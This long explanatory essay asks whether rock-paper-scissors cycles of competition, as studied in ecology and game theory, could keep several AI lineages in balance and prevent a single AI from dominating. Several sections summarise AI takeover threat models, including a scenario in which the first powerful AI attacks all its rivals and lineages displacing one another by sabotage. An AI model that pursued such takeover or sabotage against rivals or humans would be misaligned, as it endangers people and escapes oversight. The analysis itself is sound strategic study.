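# Rock-paper-scissors competition and whether it could keep many AI systems in balance

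## Competition with no overall winner, and what it would mean for AI

In the children's game rock-paper-scissors, two players each show one of three hand shapes at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The table gives the result for each row's shape against each column's shape.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | draw | loss | win |
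| **Paper** | win | draw | loss |
| **Scissors** | loss | win | draw |

Each row has one win, one loss and one draw, so no shape is best overall. Ecologists call competition *intransitive* when it contains a *cycle*, a closed chain in which each competitor beats the next and the last beats the first. In a *hierarchy*, or transitive competition, you can rank all the competitors so that each beats every one below it. Changing a single result would turn this cycle into a hierarchy. If rock also beat paper, rock would rank first, scissors second and paper last.

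Ecologists became interested in these cycles because they might let more species coexist than there are separate resources. Soliveres and Allan (2018), in *Special Feature*, describe how a cycle could arise. Three species competing for nitrogen form a hierarchy, which becomes a loop when the weakest produces a chemical that harms the strongest. They cite strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the mating strategies of a lizard as classic examples, but acknowledge that evidence from communities of many species has been rare.

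AI systems also differ in their strengths, with some cleverer and others cheaper, faster or harder to break into. Perhaps several could keep one another in check in the same way, so that none could take over.

### Why the better competitor normally takes everything

When two populations live off the same thing, the usual expectation is that one will disappear. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations do not interbreed, live in the same place and make their living in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually displaces the other completely. Hardin illustrates this with a savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes back one million, from each in proportion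 to his holdings. The depositor earning 2.01 percent eventually has all the money.

Exclusion can take a long time, though. If the two depositors start with equal sums and interest compounds yearly, the one with the slightly higher rate needs about 23,500 years to become ten times as rich as the other. At rates of 2 and 3 percent, he needs about 236 years. Exclusion is slower when the advantage is smaller, so AI developers may replace their models long before a small advantage drives any of them out.

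There are also reasons to say "normally" rather than "always". In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) pointed out that earlier proofs of the principle all assumed linear growth rates, which they considered very restrictive. Their model lets any number of species coexist on four resources. Even where exclusion happens, the winner can be hard to predict. Hardin recounts how Thomas Park and his collaborators spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions which one died out varied, however carefully the experimenters controlled the environment.

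For AI, the competing populations would be running copies of software, and the shared resources would be chips, electricity and customers' money. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that if new AIs draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers will probably grow until the resources run short, because selection favours whatever reproduces most. Programs can reproduce far faster than people. Under Hardin's rule, the AI that turns a given supply of chips and power into the most copies of itself ends up with the whole supply.

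### One AI or many

The competitors here are *AI lineages*. A lineage is a family of AI models and their running copies that descend from one developer's line of development, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. If one lineage displaced all the rest, the result might be what Bostrom (2005) called a *singleton* in *What is a Singleton?*, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The agency need not be a machine, and could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. The opposite condition is *multipolarity*, in which several independent AI systems, or the actors behind them, hold comparable power.

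People who worry about AI disagree about whether a singleton or a divided world would be worse. Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that defeat a divided world, such as arms races. But if a singleton turns out badly, nobody is left outside to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it a better example, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

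Governments have a more immediate version of this worry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear that AI could give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Other states might expect that country to threaten their survival, and they might act on that fear even while it is uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible.

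In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor a world with many AIs over a world with one. If each new superintelligence has a one in ten chance of being *aligned*, meaning that its values match humanity's, then a single superintelligence gives humanity a one in ten chance of a good outcome. In a large population of them, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and humans may also find a place in a coalition, as small states do. Much depends on whether the aligned tenth could protect humans from the rest. The two philosophers also grant that long wars among AIs could make humanity a civilian casualty.

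*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on the same choice, argues that in a world of many AIs, developers can learn from a first failure and try again. It adds that competition may favour AIs that devote no resources to human welfare, so that even a well-aligned population drifts from its values or loses influence.

### The argument in four premises

If a rock-paper-scissors cycle could hold AI lineages in balance, it would be a route to lasting multipolarity that needed no treaty and no goodwill. The argument needs four premises:

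1. AI lineages face trade-offs among capability, cheapness, speed and defence, so that being better on one of these axes means being worse on another.
2. These trade-offs produce a cycle of who displaces whom.
3. Such a cycle keeps all its members in being.
4. No lineage escapes the trade-offs for long enough to break the cycle.

Nobody appears to have argued at length that rock-paper-scissors competition could keep many AI systems in balance. The argument takes the cycle from ecology and its conclusion from writing on AI. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) comes close to that conclusion. It criticizes existing arguments for domination by a single AI and makes a case for competition among several. The more detailed arguments for multipolarity do not rely on such cycles.

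One of those routes is timing. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks all its potential rivals as soon as it can. It ends up alone if it needs less time to prepare its attack than the second AI's lag and defence time combined. With an average lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single survivor is practically certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. The outcome depends on who is ready first, not on a third party beating the leader in a different way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expresses doubt that a leader would have a decisive advantage over rivals only slightly behind.

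*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also relies on close races, and then on coalitions. Its leading AI can defeat any single rival but not several at once, so the weaker ones combine to contain it. In one-on-one contests, these AIs form a hierarchy. Their balance depends on the weaker ones seeing the danger and acting together, whereas side-blotched lizards and bacteria sustain a cycle without coordinating.

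The four premises are separate claims, and the second can fail while the first holds. In the invented example below, three lineages are equal in speed and have scores from 1 to 3 on three of the axes.

| Lineage | Capability | Cheapness | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No lineage leads on all three axes, so there is a trade-off. Suppose a lineage displaces any rival it leads on two of the three. Then A displaces B through capability and defence, B displaces C through capability and cheapness, and C displaces A through cheapness and defence, which forms a cycle. If instead the highest total wins, with capability counting double, A scores 9, B scores 8 and C scores 7, so the same three lineages form a hierarchy. Any fixed weighting of the axes gives such a ranking, perhaps with ties. A cycle therefore needs both trade-offs and contests in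 which different strengths decide different pairings.

"Displace" also needs a definite meaning, which here is that a contest leaves fewer running copies of the losing lineage. A lineage might lose its customers to a cheaper one, be outbid for chips, or lose its computers to a cyberattack. The method can vary from pair to pair, as it does with the nitrogen and the poison. A few wins on a benchmark do not show that the loser will have fewer running copies.

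The third premise is less obvious than it sounds. A cycle has no best member, but if it loses one, one of the remaining two beats the other. Without rock, for example, scissors beats paper and nothing beats scissors. For the fourth premise, suppose a new lineage D scores 3 on every axis in the table. D has *dominance on every axis*, which means it is at least as good as each rival on all of them and better on at least one. It displaces A, B and C under either rule.

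### Specialists are not a cycle

Two AI models can also coexist because they do different jobs, which requires no cycle. If hospitals buy one and game studios buy the other, neither displaces the other because they are not complete competitors in Hardin's sense.

Competition itself can make competitors differ in this way. In the experiments in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), learning agents compete across several *regimes*, or kinds of conditions, and only the best agent in each round learns from that round. Winning also strengthens an agent's preference for the regime in which it won. Two agents with the same strategy cannot both keep winning, so the agents end up dividing the regimes among themselves, even without extra reward for staying in a favourite one.

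Similar products can also coexist. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) models players who each choose a language model and then compete. In every pair of language models in its sample, both kept some market share once there were enough players, even Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, which belong to the same family. The model that was better in isolation lost some of its advantage under competition. A bad enough model would probably still have got no market share.

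One way to tell specialization from cyclic competition is to look at the competitors in pairs. Two specialists can coexist on their own, but in a pure cycle, one of any two members eliminates the other unless the third is present. Real communities may combine specialization and cycles, so *The effects of intransitive competition on coexistence* sets out to measure the contributions of both cycles and *niche partitioning*, the ecologists' name for dividing up resources. It uses a species' growth rate when rare, which is roughly a measure of whether a competitor that has nearly vanished can recover.

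The survival of several AI developers is therefore not, by itself, good evidence for a cycle. They might be specialists, or one might be displacing the others too slowly for it to show yet, as with Hardin's depositors a few years after opening their accounts. Hardin noticed a similar problem in ecology, where a believer in exclusion who sees two seemingly identical species living together assumes that they differ in some subtle way and looks for the difference. A believer in cycles could explain away awkward cases just as easily. Evidence for premise 2 would have to show which developers displace which others.

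### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling a balance among AIs stable could mean that no lineage disappears, that their shares of power stay steady, or that they do not fight. Students of international relations have long separated the first two. In a game-theoretic book on the balance of power, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) use *system stability* to mean that no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. *Resource stability* is stricter, requiring that the distribution of wealth and power change only because some economies grow more vigorously than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability* explains that under resource stability, a state can guarantee its present resources as well as its existence.

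In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, all three types can easily survive without any of them keeping a steady share. When rock is common, paper does well. Once paper is common, scissors does well, and then rock again. These swings may be harmless among lizards, but an AI lineage that held nearly all the computing power for a time might use that time to stop the next lineage in the cycle from ever replacing it. Bostrom expected something similar of any agency with a decisive technological lead, which could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

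A stable balance among AIs would not necessarily be peaceful. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares rival AIs to people playing strategy games such as *Civilization*, where alliances tend to settle into two almost perfectly balanced camps whose shares stay steady while they remain permanently at war. But a singleton might keep perfect peace after eliminating every rival.

Premise 3 implies only that no lineage disappears. The safety of the people living among these systems would depend a good deal on how the systems displace one another. If they did so by cutting prices, the cycle would be an unusual kind of competitive market, but if they used sabotage, it would be a war with no winner.

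## Mathematical models of when a three-way cycle lasts

A cycle of wins and losses alone does not guarantee the third premise, that all its members survive. Three competitors that beat one another in the same order can settle into equal shares, or their shares can swing more and more widely until only one competitor remains. Mathematical models show which conditions lead to each outcome.

### What a win gains and what a loss costs

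The simplest model is the *replicator equation*, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, so types that do better than average become more common and the rest become rarer. Suppose the three types meet at random, and a win is worth *a*, a loss −*b* and a draw 0. Each row of the table gives the payoffs to the type on the left.

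| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −b | a |
| **Paper** | a | 0 | −b |
| **Scissors** | −b | a | 0 |

If r, p and s are the population shares of rock, paper and scissors, rock's payoff is as − bp, paper's is ar − bs and scissors' is ap − br. When each type has a third of the population, all three payoffs are equal, so the shares stay constant. The important question is whether they return to a third each after a disturbance.

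In this example, rock starts at 60 percent of the population and the other two at 20 percent each. If a = 2 and b = 1, rock's payoff is 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, paper's is 1.0 and scissors' is −0.2, with an average of 0.28. Paper grows quickly, while rock starts to shrink because its payoff is slightly below average. If a = 1 and b = 2, the payoffs are −0.2, 0.2 and −1.0, with an average of −0.28. Rock's payoff is then slightly above average, so it keeps growing even though it already has most of the population. The next table follows both cases for four steps of a quarter of a time unit each.

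| Step | Rock, paper, scissors (%) when a = 2, b = 1 | Rock, paper, scissors (%) when a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 60.0, 20.0, 20.0 |
| 1 | 58.8, 23.6, 17.6 | 61.2, 22.4, 16.4 |
| 2 | 56.3, 27.8, 15.8 | 61.0, 25.5, 13.4 |
| 3 | 52.8, 32.5, 14.7 | 59.5, 29.4, 11.1 |
| 4 | 48.4, 37.5, 14.0 | 56.4, 34.2, 9.4 |

If the same steps continue, scissors falls to about 14 percent in the first case and paper then peaks at 56 percent, below rock's opening 60, so the swings are shrinking. In the second case scissors falls to 7 percent and paper peaks at 81, so the swings are growing. Near equal shares, each full turn of the cycle cuts a disturbance to about 30 percent of its former size when a = 2 and b = 1, and more than triples it when a = 1 and b = 2.

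The same thing happens from any other unequal start with all three types present. The reason lies in the product of the three shares, which is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and zero when any type is missing. Under the replicator equation, this product grows at the rate (a − b) × (1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)). The second factor is zero at equal shares and positive everywhere else, so the sign of a − b determines whether the product rises or falls. If a exceeds b, the product rises as the shares approach one third each. If b exceeds a, it falls towards zero as the shares spiral outward. If a equals b, it stays constant, and the shares cycle forever around a closed loop whose size depends on where they started.

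The winner's gain, a, equals the loser's loss, b, when competitors fight over a fixed resource, because the winner takes whatever the loser gives up. This would be roughly true of AI lineages that mainly took customers from one another. If they fought by sabotage and destroyed more than they captured, b would exceed a, and the cycle would tend to break down.

### Ever longer spells at the top

The replicator equation follows shares and ignores the size of the whole population. In *Nonlinear aspects of competition between three species* (1975), May and Leonard instead followed the sizes of three populations, x, y and z, each of which would level off at 1 if it were alone:

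dx/dt = x(1 − x − βy − αz)

dy/dt = y(1 − αx − y − βz)

dz/dt = z(1 − βx − αy − z)

In the first equation, the 1 stands for natural growth, −x for crowding by the population's own members, and the last two terms for harm from the two rivals. Suppose α is below 1 and β is above 1. When the first population is established and the other two are rare, the second grows at the rate 1 − α and the third shrinks at the rate β − 1, so the second displaces the first. By the same reasoning, the third displaces the second, and the first displaces the third.

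All three populations settle at steady levels if α + β is less than 2, meaning that the two rivals on average harm a population less than its own crowding does. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.2, for example, each population levels off at 1/2.7, or about 0.37.

If α + β is more than 2, the populations take turns on top, and each turn lasts longer than the one before. For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 2, the third population shrinks at a rate of 1 while the first is on top. When the second takes over, the third recovers at a rate of only 0.5. It therefore takes twice as long to recover as it spent shrinking, and the second population stays on top all that time, so each turn is twice as long as the last.

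The predicted populations soon become impossibly small. In a spell of 10 time units, the shrinking population falls to about one part in 22,000 of its former size. In the next spell, which lasts 20 units, the population then shrinking falls to one part in 485 million. If each population had a million individuals before its fall, about 45 would remain after the first fall and 0.002 of an individual after the second.

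In *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*, Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026) studied the special case in which α is zero, so β alone must stay below 2. Above that value, the losing populations in such simulations become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle, and the cycle gets stuck. The team had to track the logarithms of the populations instead.

Mathematically, no competitor has died out. But an observer during one of the long spells would see a single winner and could not easily tell that another takeover was coming. The condition also means that, when every competitor can reach every other, a cycle of mild harm is more likely to last than a cycle of devastating harm. This counts against the hope that AI lineages might deter one another with powerful attacks.

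### How chance removes members

These equations treat a population as infinitely divisible, so a type's share can become as small as you like and still recover. In a real population of N individuals, the smallest possible share above zero is 1/N. Once a type loses its last individual, nothing in the model brings it back.

Chance can drive types extinct even when the equations predict endless circling. Each random birth or death moves the population from one closed loop to a neighbouring one. Nothing pulls it back, so it drifts until one type disappears. One of the remaining two then beats the other. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) shows this in a simulation of 200 individuals, where the population spirals erratically outward until two of the three types are extinct.

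How long a three-way cycle lasts before one type dies out depends on how the types' shares of the population change. If the shares circle endlessly in the equations, the average time to extinction is proportional to the number of individuals, as *Zero-One Survival Behavior of Cyclically Competing Species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2009) explains. If the equations return the shares to a balance, the time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population may keep all three types for longer than any period of practical interest, though it will still eventually lose one. If the equations move the shares away from the balance, a larger population extends the time much less.

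Occasional conversion between types can prevent the outward spiral. In the model that Szolnoki and colleagues review, every type occasionally produces individuals of the other two, which replenishes whichever type is running low. When killing and reproduction both happen at a rate of 1, the three types settle into steady coexistence if each converts to each of the others at a rate above 1/24. Just below that rate, they oscillate regularly, without the ever longer spells. The nearest equivalent for AI might be developers copying a rival's approach once it has become rare, although that preserves the approach and not necessarily the lineage.

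### Why distance helps

In the models so far, any individual could meet any other. If individuals meet only their neighbours, different places can be at different stages of the cycle. Rock may die out in one area while it flourishes in another, and later it can spread back.

In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (2007), Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey worked out how much individuals can move before the cycle breaks down. They simulated a square grid in which each site was empty or held one individual of three types. An individual could kill a neighbour of the type it beats, leaving an empty site, or reproduce into an empty site next to it. It could also move by swapping places with a neighbour or entering an adjacent empty site. The more often individuals moved, the higher their *mobility*, which is roughly the fraction of the grid that one individual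 explores in a unit of time.

When killing and reproduction occurred at equal rates, the threshold mobility was about 0.00045, or one part in 2,200 of the grid. Below it, all three types survived, chasing one another in rotating spiral waves, but above it only one survived, and which one was random. In 500 to 2,000 simulations on grids of 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites, the change became sharper as the grid grew.

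The threshold depends on the width of the spirals, which grows with the square root of the mobility, so quadrupling the mobility doubles the width. Once a spiral's width exceeds about 0.8 of the grid's side, the spiral no longer fits. The whole grid then moves through the cycle in step, and no area is left where a losing type can survive.

For bacteria on a 10-centimetre Petri dish, Reichenbach and colleagues estimated the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* swimming in very soft agar can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second, which would be too fast for the cycle to last, but a firmer gel slows them down.

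Local contact can reverse the effect of faster killing. On the grid, faster killing breaks the spirals into smaller patches, which Szolnoki and colleagues note favours coexistence. Adding enough permanent shortcuts between distant sites undoes the benefit of local contact, because the swings become so large that the system always ends with one type. Temporary long-distance contacts do not have this effect.

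Some of these results may depend partly on the use of a grid. *Stability and Evolution in Rock-paper-scissors Ecologies*, a doctoral thesis (Mansfield, 2006), replaced the grid with continuous space, in which individuals stay put but their offspring can land at any point. Three types could sometimes coexist there even when offspring travelled far, which they could not do on the grid. The threshold of 0.00045 is therefore specific to one model and should not be expected elsewhere. The broader finding, that local contact protects a cycle, has much more support. National markets or networks cut off from the internet might provide some of the separation AI lineages would need, but a service that anyone in the world can buy at once provides very little.

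### The survival of the weakest

Real competitors are rarely equal in strength. Frean and Abraham (2001), in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, considered a cycle of three species with unequal competitive ability. They concluded that the least competitive species can be expected to have the largest population and to be the least likely to die out when a finite population oscillates.

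In a three-way cycle, a type can become more common by competing less strongly. Each type has an *invasion rate*, the speed at which it takes over places from the type it beats. If all three rates are 1, each type has a third of the places at the balance point. If rock's rate is halved, rock takes places from scissors more slowly, so scissors become more common and paper becomes less common. Paper displaces rock, so less paper means more rock. At the new balance point, rock has 40 percent of the places, scissors 40 percent and paper 20 percent.

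In Mansfield's general formula, each type's share at the balance point equals the invasion rate of the type it beats, divided by the sum of all three invasion rates. A type therefore does well when the type it beats invades quickly, because that holds down the third type, which beats the first.

The formula also shows that the weakest type is not always the most common. With invasion rates of 0.4 for rock, 0.6 for scissors and 1 for paper, rock makes up 30 percent of the population, scissors 50 percent and paper 20 percent. Paper, the fastest invader, is the rarest, and scissors, which beats paper, is the most common. If scissors and paper swap rates, rock, still the weakest, becomes the most common at 50 percent.

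When chance breaks an unequal cycle, the type that beats the weakest one is the most likely to disappear first, because it is the rarest of the three. The weakest then faces only the competitor it can beat. In simulations by Berr and colleagues, the weakest was usually the sole survivor in populations of more than about 100 individuals, and its chance of surviving approached certainty as the population grew. Below about 20 individuals, the type that took part in the fewest contests was the most likely to survive.

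Too much strength can backfire in the same way. In *Monitoring biodiversity on highly reactive rock-paper-scissors models*, Bazeia, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) let one species attack all its neighbouring victims at once, while the others attacked one at a time. On a grid of 500 × 500 sites, the strong species ended up the rarest because suppressing its victim allowed its own enemy to multiply. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes experiments that also looked for the effect among strains of *E. coli*.

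"Weakest" here, however, means only that the type is slow to beat the one rival it can beat. A competitor that loses to both rivals doesn't get this advantage, and one that improves enough to beat both is no longer in the cycle.

Frean and Abraham argued that evolution works against restraint, because the most competitive individuals within a species leave the most offspring, even though the species as a whole then declines. They compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared pasture by each grazing too many animals, except that here the "tragedy" helps to maintain diversity. Mansfield also discusses a spatial simulation by Johnson and Seinen (2002), in which one species' invasion rate could evolve while the other two stayed fixed. The rate rose to a limit and stopped, because overly competitive individuals tended to die out in their own neighbourhood.

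Unlike bacteria, an AI developer could in principle understand this and restrain its lineage on purpose. But the developer would have to be confident that it was in a cycle, because in an ordinary hierarchy holding back would mean losing.

### Four or more competitors

There may well be more than three AI lineages, and larger groups can contain many cycles at once. Allesina and Levine (2011) built a model in which species compete for several limiting factors, and different factors decide which species wins in different pairings. The model allowed for potentially limitless biodiversity, according to the news release *Rock-paper-scissors tournaments explain ecological diversity* (2011). Levine said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that two limiting factors are enough if there is a trade-off between them. A few of the weakest species die out, and the rest remain in a larger stalemate.

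This makes balance among AIs more plausible, since capability and low price could be two such factors, as long as customers did not all weigh them the same way.

A newcomer cannot always join an existing balance. Suppose that every pair has a winner and that all wins and losses count equally. Five competitors can each beat two others and lose to two, but four cannot each have as many wins as losses, because each has three opponents. In this kind of model, only an odd number can remain in balance, even if some competitors are more common than others. For example, a newcomer that beats paper and scissors but loses to rock does at least as well as scissors against every opponent, and it also beats scissors directly. Scissors disappears, and the newcomer takes its place in a new cycle of three.

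In the simulated communities of *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, species coexisted despite strong competition, but the fraction of trios that formed rock-paper-scissors cycles fell as the number of species rose, so the survival of many competitors does not imply many cycles.

Murdie and colleagues examined a different arrangement of four, in which each member competes only with its two neighbours in the ring. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A and C do not compete with each other, and neither do B and D. When competition is strong enough, two opposite members eliminate the other two, so the four do not take turns at the top as three do. A helps C by harming B, and C helps A by harming D. They do this without any agreement, and the more either one grows, the more it helps the other. Whether A and C win or B and D do depends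 on the starting numbers.

In a ring of three, each competitor's victim is also the enemy of its enemy, so a competitor that succeeds destroys its own protection. In a ring of four, the enemy of a competitor's enemy is its ally, and the ring divides into two teams. With five or any larger odd number, dividing into teams leaves one member over, and under strong competition the takeovers continue, now between partial alliances.

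The change from three species to four can be gradual. Murdie and colleagues modelled a fourth species whose role could be adjusted from harmless bystander to full member of the ring. Under strong competition, the takeovers continued when the fourth species was nearly a bystander, and the alliance formed when it was a full member. In between, small changes in the strength of competition could change the outcome, and for some values three of the four species settled into coexistence. Szolnoki and colleagues describe a four-type model on a grid in which the outcome also depends on movement, with three-way cycling prevailing at low mobility and a two-member alliance at high mobility.

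Such an alliance would end the cycle but leave two AI lineages, which is still a form of multipolarity. It would last only as long as the two had nothing to compete for. In the model, the allies never harm each other, but two AI lineages that had just taken over their rivals' chips and customers might well start competing for the rest.

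## What theory says when one competitor improves on every axis

In the models so far, who beats whom is fixed from the start, but AI developers change it whenever they release a better system. The fourth premise fails if one lineage improves in capability, cost, speed and defence together, by enough and for long enough to break the cycle.

### Why a competitor that is at least as good everywhere cannot lose

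Suppose that raising a competitor's score on any axis never lowers its advantage over a rival. Then a lineage that scores higher than a rival on every axis cannot lose to it. To see why, let f(x, y) be the advantage that a competitor with scores x has over one with scores y. A positive value means that x wins, and f(y, x) = −f(x, y). A competitor has no advantage over a copy of itself, so f(y, y) = 0. If one of the two copies then has its scores raised from y to x, one axis at a time, no step lowers its advantage, so f(x, y) is at least zero.

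The same assumption rules out dominance between any two members of a three-way cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A is at least as good as B on every axis. Then A must do at least as well against C as B does, so A beats C, which contradicts the cycle. Each member must therefore be ahead of each of the others on at least one axis. A longer cycle can contain a dominated member, but removing that member always leaves a shorter cycle.

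The proof concerns single contests, and in the previous section the fastest invader in a cycle could end up the rarest. But a dominant lineage does at least as well against every opponent as the rival it dominates does, so under the replicator equation its share never falls relative to the rival's. Larger and more aggressive wall lizards may have ended a balance among colour morphs in roughly this way.

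The assumption could be wrong. For example, a lineage's extra capability might hurt it by alarming its rivals into combining against it.

### When strengths add up to a single score

Trade-offs alone do not make a cycle, since adding each lineage's strengths into one total always gives a ranking. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, a study of how people choose between options with several qualities, Tversky (1969) pointed out that any other rule that scores each option without reference to the alternative also produces a ranking.

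People can also compare two options one quality at a time and then add up the comparisons. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, this method avoids cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size, so that a lead of 4 points counts exactly twice as much as a lead of 2. The method then gives the same answers as adding up scores. If differences in even one quality don't count proportionally, some possible set of options forms a cycle, although the options on sale may not include such a set.

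Customers who ignore small differences do not respond to differences in proportion to their size. Suppose they ignore capability gaps of less than three points and buy the cheaper model instead. Three models score 90, 88 and 86 for capability, with lower prices for lower scores. Customers choose the 88 over the 90 and the 86 over the 88 because of price, but they choose the 90 over the 86 because of capability. Tversky's own example is a car buyer who accepts one accessory after another because each adds little to the price. He ends up with a car that costs $504 more than the basic model, which he may then prefer.

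*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes an experiment by May (1954) that gives some idea of how often people choose like this. May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen chose in a cycle, all in the same direction, as they would have if they had counted the qualities on which each candidate was ahead. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. The choices were hypothetical, and companies buying AI may be more careful.

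Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each customer's ranking is consistent. If one customer ranks three models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three customers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### An example with four lineages

In this invented example, the lineage that leads on more axes wins.

| Lineage | Capability | Cheapness | Speed | Defence |
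|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

B beats A by three axes to one, and C beats B, D beats C and A beats D by the same margin. A and C draw 2–2, as do B and D. The four lineages therefore form a cycle, although each has the same total of 10.

Now suppose A's developer raises all four of its scores by the same amount while the others stand still.

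| Gain on every axis | A against B | A against C | A against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loses 1–3 | draws 2–2 | wins 3–1 |
| 0.5 | loses 1–3 | draws 2–2 | wins 3–1 |
| 1.5 | wins 4–0 | draws 2–2 | wins 3–1 |
| 2.5 | wins 4–0 | wins 4–0 | wins 3–1 |
| 3.5 | wins 4–0 | wins 4–0 | wins 4–0 |

A gain of 0.5 on every axis does not change any result, because A is still behind on the same axes. If totals decided the contests, the same gain would let A beat everyone. A cycle can therefore persist when one member improves somewhat on every axis.

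At 1.5, A beats B, which ends the cycle, but A still draws with C and so may not end up alone. In the replicator equation, with a win worth 1, a loss worth −1 and equal starting shares for all four, B and D die out while A and C remain, with A holding more than half. At 2.5, A beats everyone and takes the whole population, even though D is still ahead of it on defence. A leads on every axis only at 3.5. A lineage can therefore end the cycle, and even eliminate all its rivals, well before it leads on every axis.

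Raising A's capability alone never breaks the cycle, because A already leads everyone on capability. But a gain of 1.5 on any one of A's other axes turns its loss to B into a draw, which breaks the cycle. A developer that keeps improving what it is already best at may therefore threaten a balance less than one that fixes its weaknesses.

Competitors can form a cycle even when each one beats the next on almost every axis. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that a rule requiring a lead on at least 11 of 12 axes can produce a cycle among twelve options. The scores would follow the pattern in the table, with each lineage's row shifted one place from the row above.

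The example covers only which competitor beats which. Strong competition could eliminate two of the four even if none of them improved, as in the four-member ring of Murdie and colleagues.

### How long a lead has to last

A lineage that is better on every axis gains share, but a slight advantage may take years to matter. The replicator equation subtracts the same population average from every lineage's payoff, so the ratio of two lineages' shares changes only with the difference between their payoffs, s. If a lineage keeps an advantage of s per month for T months, the ratio of its share to its rivals' combined share grows by a factor of e^(sT).

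With s = 0.2, for example, the ratio grows by about 22 percent a month. A lineage with a quarter of the population starts at a ratio of 1 to 3. After six months the ratio has grown by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, to 1.1, and the lineage's share is about 53 percent. The table compares this with s = 0.05.

| Months in the lead | Share when s = 0.05 | Share when s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
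| 3 | 28% | 38% |
| 6 | 31% | 53% |
| 12 | 38% | 79% |
| 24 | 53% | 98% |

Only the product of s and T matters, so a small advantage over two years has the same effect as one four times as large over six months. The arithmetic is the same as in Hardin's example of two bank depositors, but the gap between the interest rates is much bigger here.

Rivals rarely go two years without improving. If the advantage starts at 0.2 and shrinks steadily to nothing over twelve months, the leader reaches 53 percent, the same share as after six months at a constant 0.2. If rivals instead halve the remaining advantage every three months, the leader's share never passes 44 percent. How long AI developers' leads actually last therefore matters at least as much here as how large they are.

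Lineages could also take turns in the lead. Suppose four lineages start with equal shares, and each in turn grows faster than the others by 0.2 a month for six months. The last in line falls to about 9 percent before its turn comes, but by the end of the round all four are back at 25 percent. With turns of 24 months, the last in line falls to about 0.3 percent, and its developer might well run out of money before its turn. Several lineages could last this way without any rock-paper-scissors relation between them, because at every moment one lineage beats all the others.

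The calculation assumes that s does not depend on the leader's share. If a bigger share pays for more chips and research, the leader's advantage may grow with its share, and these figures would understate the danger. They would overstate it if customers deliberately kept a second supplier.

### Why similar competitors tend to form a ranking

The discussion so far has set no limits on how contests turn scores into wins. Cebra and Strang (2024) showed in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that for a broad class of contests, competitors that are similar enough almost always form a hierarchy, even if very different ones would form cycles.

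*Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* (Cebra and Strang, 2022) splits a table of pairwise advantages into two parts. The *ranked* part is what you would get by giving each competitor one rating and subtracting. The *cyclic component* is the remainder, which no set of ratings can explain. According to the paper, similarity favours the ranked part because an advantage that depends smoothly on the competitors' traits is nearly linear when those traits differ only slightly, just as a smooth curve looks straight when you zoom in far enough. A linear advantage is always a difference between two ratings, so it cannot contain a cycle.

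The cycles come from the next term in the approximation, which multiplies a trait of one competitor by a different trait of the other. For example, one lineage's skill at attack might matter more when its rival's defence is weak. When all the differences shrink to a tenth of their size, the linear term shrinks to a tenth, but a product of two differences shrinks to a hundredth.

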